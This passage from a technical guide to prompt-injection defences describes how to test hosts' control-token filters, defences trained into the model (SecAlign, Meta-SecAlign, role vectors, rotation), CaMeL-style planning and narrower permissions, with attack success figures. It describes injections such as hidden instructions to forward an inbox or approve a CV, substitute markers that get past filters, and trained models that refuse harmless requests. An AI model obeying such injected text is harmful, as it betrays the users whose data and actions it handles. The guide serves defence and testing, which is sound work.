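The result is clearer if the test message contains ten copies of the marker with an ordinary word between them, and the comparison message contains the same words without the markers. The markers should add about ten tokens if the host uses reserved ids and about sixty if it uses subwords, a difference too large for an extra token at a boundary to obscure.

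| Tokens that one marker adds | Most likely explanation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| One | The marker became a reserved id | The host replaced it with a one-token substitute, or counts with a different program |
| The expected number of subwords | The host re-encodes markers | The host counts with a different program, or the string isn't a control token in this model |
| Several, but not the expected number | The host replaced the marker | The model has a different tokenizer from the published one |
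| None | The host deleted the marker | The host's counts are unreliable |
| An error instead of a count | The host rejects markers | The serving software failed |

A count of one is fairly strong evidence that the marker got through, because a tokenizer rarely has a single ordinary token for a dozen letters and punctuation marks. It isn't proof, since a host may calculate the bill separately from the prompt. The customer can show the provider the result and ask how it encodes the text.

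A count of several tokens is easier to misread, because an unfiltered model also splits markers that aren't control tokens in its vocabulary, as Llama does with Qwen's. The customer therefore has to check the marker's spelling against the files for the exact model version. With a closed model, whose control tokens are secret, the customer can't tell whether the filter works even if every known marker splits into several tokens.

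Documentation can make one explanation more likely. For example, if Mistral's own service counted a control token's text as several tokens, that would fit Mistral AI's statement that users will never inject its control tokens.

The customer should test role markers and tool-protocol tokens separately, in both user messages and tool results. If a Qwen3 service reports several tokens for a role marker but only one for the marker that opens a tool result, the host has probably turned on the Hugging Face switch without separately handling the tool-protocol tokens it misses.

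A second, weaker check is to ask the model to copy its own marker. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models copied their markers far more reliably when the markers were re-encoded as subwords than when there was no filter. Repeated correct copies therefore suggest that the filter is re-encoding the marker, but a failed copy is weak evidence either way.

Customers shouldn't send image or video placeholders to a shared service, because a crash could interrupt other people's work.

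### What a pass leaves open

A filter that passes every check still removes only the reserved ids. When Zhan and colleagues searched for substitute markers, the attack's success rate recovered to within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of its undefended level on four models. On Llama 3.1 it reached 92.2 percent, compared with 98.0 percent undefended. An audit report should therefore record a pass as "no typed text became a reserved id", not as protection against prompt injection.

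### When to repeat the test

A passing test result applies only to the combination of files and software that the operator tested, because the same model files can produce a different prompt in different software. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an ordinary formatting error of this kind. vLLM didn't give Kimi K2's template the setting that adds the final assistant marker, so the prompt stopped right after the user's message. Most of the tool-call failures disappeared when the developer built the prompt outside vLLM.

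A small edit to a configuration file can also change which tokens a filter covers. For example, mgrella's *Remove `tool_call` from special tokens* proposed removing the opening and closing tool-call tokens from one model's list of special tokens. If an operator relied on the Hugging Face switch and then downloaded such an update, the filter could no longer cover either token.

Converted models need a separate test. llama.cpp's *llama : fix pre-tokenization of non-special added tokens* improved how the conversion program identifies which added tokens are control tokens. Users had to convert their models again to get the fix, because updating the program did not correct existing model files.

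The full test, in order, is as follows.

| Check | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Type every control token with the filter off | Each one produces its reserved id | The spelling is wrong, the text never arrived, or the software already encodes it separately |
| Repeat in every untrusted channel with the filter on | No reserved id occurs more often than with an ordinary word | Typed text can still become a control token in that channel |
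| Look separately at tool-protocol and reasoning tokens | The same result as for role markers | The filter covers only tokens that the developer declared special |
| Compare the template's own markers before and after filtering | The same ids in the same order | The filter runs after the template, or the switch splits genuine markers |
| Encode leading spaces, accents, emoji and real documents | The same ids as the normal tokenizer, except at boundaries with the template | The encoder skips one of the tokenizer's stages |
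| Type image and video placeholders on a separate server | No extra reserved ids, and the server keeps running | The filter misses them, or the serving software needs an update |
| Repeat some cases as live requests | The same ids as in the test | The live service uses a different template, tool list or filter |
| On a hosted service, compare token counts | For a re-encoding filter, the published tokenizer's number of subwords | One token suggests a reserved id; other results need an explanation from the provider |
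| Repeat everything after a change of model, template, configuration or serving version | The same passes as before | The change opened a gap, and the operator should return to the previous version until it is closed |

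## What to add for attacks that pass the filter

An injection written in plain words contains no control tokens, so a token filter won't catch it. In Zhan and colleagues' InjecAgent tests, plain instructions made Llama 3.1 call the attacker's tool in about half the cases. Defences against such injections either change the model so that it gives less weight to instructions from the wrong source, or limit the damage it can do if it obeys them.

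### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Wallace and colleagues used two kinds of examples to teach a model the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into separate instructions and put these in messages of different rank. The model learned to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent.

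Another model wrote some of the training attacks, and the researchers rewarded it for injections into web results that confused the target. The training left out injections from other tools, attempts to extract passwords, and jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training. The trained model still resisted these up to 34 percent better. It kept its general abilities, but it more often refused harmless questions about its system prompt and harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

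A model could do well on such tests by recognising what attacks look like, without using the roles. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a version of GPT-3.5 trained on data modelled on Wallace's. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests. The researchers added a sentence telling it to ignore that rule, either in the user's message, where it should have no effect, or in the system message, where it has the developer's authority.

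The trained model refused 99.8 percent of the time in the first case and 99.2 percent in the second, compared with 100 and 74 percent for the original model, so the training had made the model less sensitive to roles. The test was small, and because OpenAI hasn't shared its training data, the result applies only to an imitation of its method.

StruQ, the source of the repeating deletion filter, also trains the model. Chen and colleagues include training examples in which the data contain a second instruction and the correct answer doesn't follow it. They report that the models withstood a wide range of attacks written by people and became more resistant to attacks found by automatic search.

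*SecAlign* (2024) also shows the model the wrong answer. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, give an example in which the user asks for a recipe and the data consist of the word "Omelette" and a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer, $y_w$, is a recipe, and the rejected answer, $y_l$, is about yoga. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the probability that the model in training gives an answer to the whole prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability from the original model. Each answer $y$ then has a score,

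$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. Training minimises the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely and the yoga answer less likely, relative to the original model.

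SecAlign put its practice injections at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that this can teach a model to ignore the last instruction in a prompt, whoever wrote it. In one AgentDojo task, a model trained this way returned an empty reply when the user asked it to adjust a rent payment. Meta-SecAlign therefore puts about half of the injections at the start. It also takes its sample answers from the model being trained, because SecAlign's sample answers came from a much older model.

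The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B in percent.

| Measure | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
| Web-browsing tasks completed without an attack (WASP) | 62.2 | 45.9 | 59.5 |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 14.7 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Attack success, InjecAgent | 53.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Attack success, unrelated instructions in data (SEP) | 99.7 | 12.4 | 4.0 |
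| Attack success, text found by automatic search (AlpacaFarm) | 98.1 | 53.8 | 47.1 |

SecAlign's perfect score against AgentDojo attacks is weak evidence of security, because an agent that completes only 6 percent of its tasks does little that an attacker could redirect. Meta-SecAlign's gain in completed tasks is specific to this model, which had often repeated its tool calls or failed to make one. On Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning off, completed tasks fell slightly, from 89.7 to 87.6 percent, while attack success fell from 26.7 to 2.2 percent.

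The automatic search in the last row uses the model's own weights to find text that makes the model follow the injected instructions, and it still worked almost half the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that published defences often weaken when attackers adapt to them.

Chen and colleagues also tested closed models by putting injections in the output of a dummy tool. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3 percent against Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, whose injected instructions are mostly harmless extra tasks, the rates were 52.6 and 74.6 percent. The closed models may be better at recognising a harmful action than at ignoring every instruction in data. Both models have successors, and the attacks were fixed, so these results are weak evidence of how the latest models would fare against a determined attacker.

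Models trained to resist these attacks still need the filter. Meta-SecAlign assumes that untrusted text can't break out of its own message, which a correct encoder ensures. Zhan and colleagues suggest running their fixed-text comparison on models trained this way to see whether the training removes the authority of reserved ids or only teaches the model to spot familiar attacks.

The application also has to assign each piece of text the right role. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats this as a security requirement, because a model trained to trust the system role will also trust a stranger's text that the application puts there.

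### Marking every token with its source

A chat template marks a message's source only at its start and end. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that this signal is likely to fade over a long input, such as a novel to be summarised. They add a role vector to each token's vector, using a different one for system text, user text, third-party data and the model's output. The software chooses the role vector according to the message's source, so nothing an attacker types can change it. The four role vectors add only 16,384 parameters to a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries.

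Wu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B with and without these vectors, then tested whether instructions hidden in data could make it print a particular word. When the training contained no attacks, the model with role vectors resisted 66.4 percent of the injections, compared with 50.6 percent for a model that had only special tokens between the parts. The largest gain was against a forged answer followed by a new request, where resistance rose from 7.2 to 40.4 percent.

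When the training data did include attacks, both models resisted nearly all injections of the same kind. Against injections in positions that were not in the training data, the role vectors raised resistance from 82.9 to 90.3 percent.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the vector of every data token by 90 degrees instead of adding anything to it. Suppose that the token "delete" has the vector (3, 1, 2, 4). In an instruction, the model receives this vector unchanged. In data, the software takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$:

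$$(3, 1, 2, 4) \rightarrow (-1, 3, -4, 2).$$

The new vector is as long as the old one and at a right angle to it, since multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results gives $-3 + 3 - 8 + 8 = 0$. The rotation also preserves the relations between words. If "remove" is (3, 2, 2, 4), its distance from "delete" is 1. As data it becomes (−2, 3, −4, 2), which is still at a distance of 1 from the rotated "delete". The model can therefore keep much of what it knows about the words while learning to treat rotated ones as material to process. If an email claims to come from the system, its vectors are still rotated.

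Zverev and colleagues trained six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples, none of them attacks. They then placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data, and scored how well each model obeyed it in the first case and ignored it in the second. The rotation raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 points. Average attack success fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent for instructions hidden in text, and from 15.3 to 8.8 percent in tasks involving code. However, on the code tasks, attacks on Llama 2 13B succeeded slightly more often with the rotation.

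Another experiment shows that the rotation itself matters. When the researchers gave the injected words their ordinary vectors and changed nothing else, the trained model obeyed those words nearly twice as often.

In the same tests, adding role vectors barely changed the average success rate of attacks using hidden instructions, which casts doubt on Wu and colleagues' method. Zverev and colleagues found that the source could be identified perfectly from the added vectors at the model's first layer but less well in later layers, where the rotation remained easier to detect. The two groups' results don't directly contradict each other, because Zverev and colleagues' comparison model also had an explanation of the two parts in its prompt, and the groups tested mostly different models.

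Wang and colleagues mark the source of each message by adding a gap between the position numbers that a model receives with the tokens. If the system message ends at position 8, the user's message would normally start at 9. With a gap of 512, it starts at 521, and the tokens inside each message keep their order. The model then learns from examples what the gap means.

On Llama 3 8B, trained without attacks, this raised resistance from 33 to 62 percent against one set of attempts to extract the system prompt, but lowered it from 90 to 85 percent against another. Retraining the vectors of the control tokens, a more obvious way to strengthen the boundary, raised the first figure only to 35 percent.

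Adding training examples with the system and user text swapped helped even more on that set, bringing ordinary training to 96 percent. But the model had then learned to trust whatever came first. Putting a few general sentences before the developer's main instruction made it vulnerable again, and the position gap reduced this problem. Wang and colleagues argue that a developer who relies on examples alone will keep finding new shortcuts of this kind.

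The published tests cited here don't cover models larger than 13 billion parameters or conversations with several turns, so the value of these three methods for a large agent is uncertain.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The design assumes that a model may obey the text it reads. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, one model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the plan, records where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

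Suppose a user asks for meeting notes to be sent to everyone listed in a calendar entry. The plan is to read the entry, extract the addresses and send the notes. An injection in the entry can't add a step that forwards the user's inbox, because the first model never reads the entry. But it can still add the attacker's address to the list. The policy therefore has to specify whether confidential notes may be sent to an address from an untrusted source.

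This protects the agent's actions better than its conclusions. If a candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve them, the second model may return "approve", and the plan will use that value. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) counts an attack as stopped if the tool policy refused every tool call the attacker needed, but attacks that only change the agent's output can still count as successes.

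Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks at comparable task performance. *AgentSys* (2026) tested it with GPT-4o-mini and found that attack success fell from 30.7 percent to zero, but the agent completed less than half as many harmless tasks as it did without the defence.

*AgentSys* attributes the drop in completed tasks to CaMeL's rigid plans, though it proposes a competing design. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the drop will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. An application builder should measure completed tasks with the product's own model before adopting CaMeL.

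Simple limits on permissions are much easier to add. Wallace and colleagues' email assistant could forward the whole inbox because it had a forwarding tool. An assistant that only summarises messages doesn't need that tool, and without it the injection fails even if the model follows the injected instruction.

Permissions help less when the agent needs a dangerous tool for its work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent allowed to send email can still leak data in a message that looks normal. The builder can restrict recipients to the user's contacts, or require the user's approval before anything leaves the company. But frequent approval requests take time, and people may start to accept them without reading them.

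### What each layer costs and who can add it

| Layer | Who can add it | Main cost | Does it cover a hostile user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-hierarchy training | Model developer | Training data for every level; some harmless requests refused | Yes |
| SecAlign or Meta-SecAlign | Model developer, or a host that can train an open-weight model | Training; SecAlign also severely reduced agents' usefulness | No, it treats the user as trusted |
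| Role vectors, rotation or position gaps | Model developer, or a host that can both train the model and change its serving software | Training and custom software | Partly |
| CaMeL | Application builder | A second model, policies to write, possibly fewer completed tasks | No, it treats the user as trusted |
| Fewer tools, narrower permissions, approvals | Application builder | Lost features and users' time | Partly, by limiting what anyone can make the agent do |

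The trained defences add no work when the model runs. Meta has released the weights of its 8B and 70B Meta-SecAlign models, so a host can serve either one without training it. The rotation and the role vectors need software that passes each token's source to the model. A host that uses source-aware encoding has already done part of that work.

Developers who use a closed model can't change its training or its vectors. They can put outside text in the tool role, where the provider is most likely to have trained the model not to follow instructions, and remove tools the product doesn't need. Removing tools is the better first step because it works even when the model fails to recognise an attack. CaMeL is worth the overhead mainly when an agent has to read untrusted text and also handle money or confidential data.
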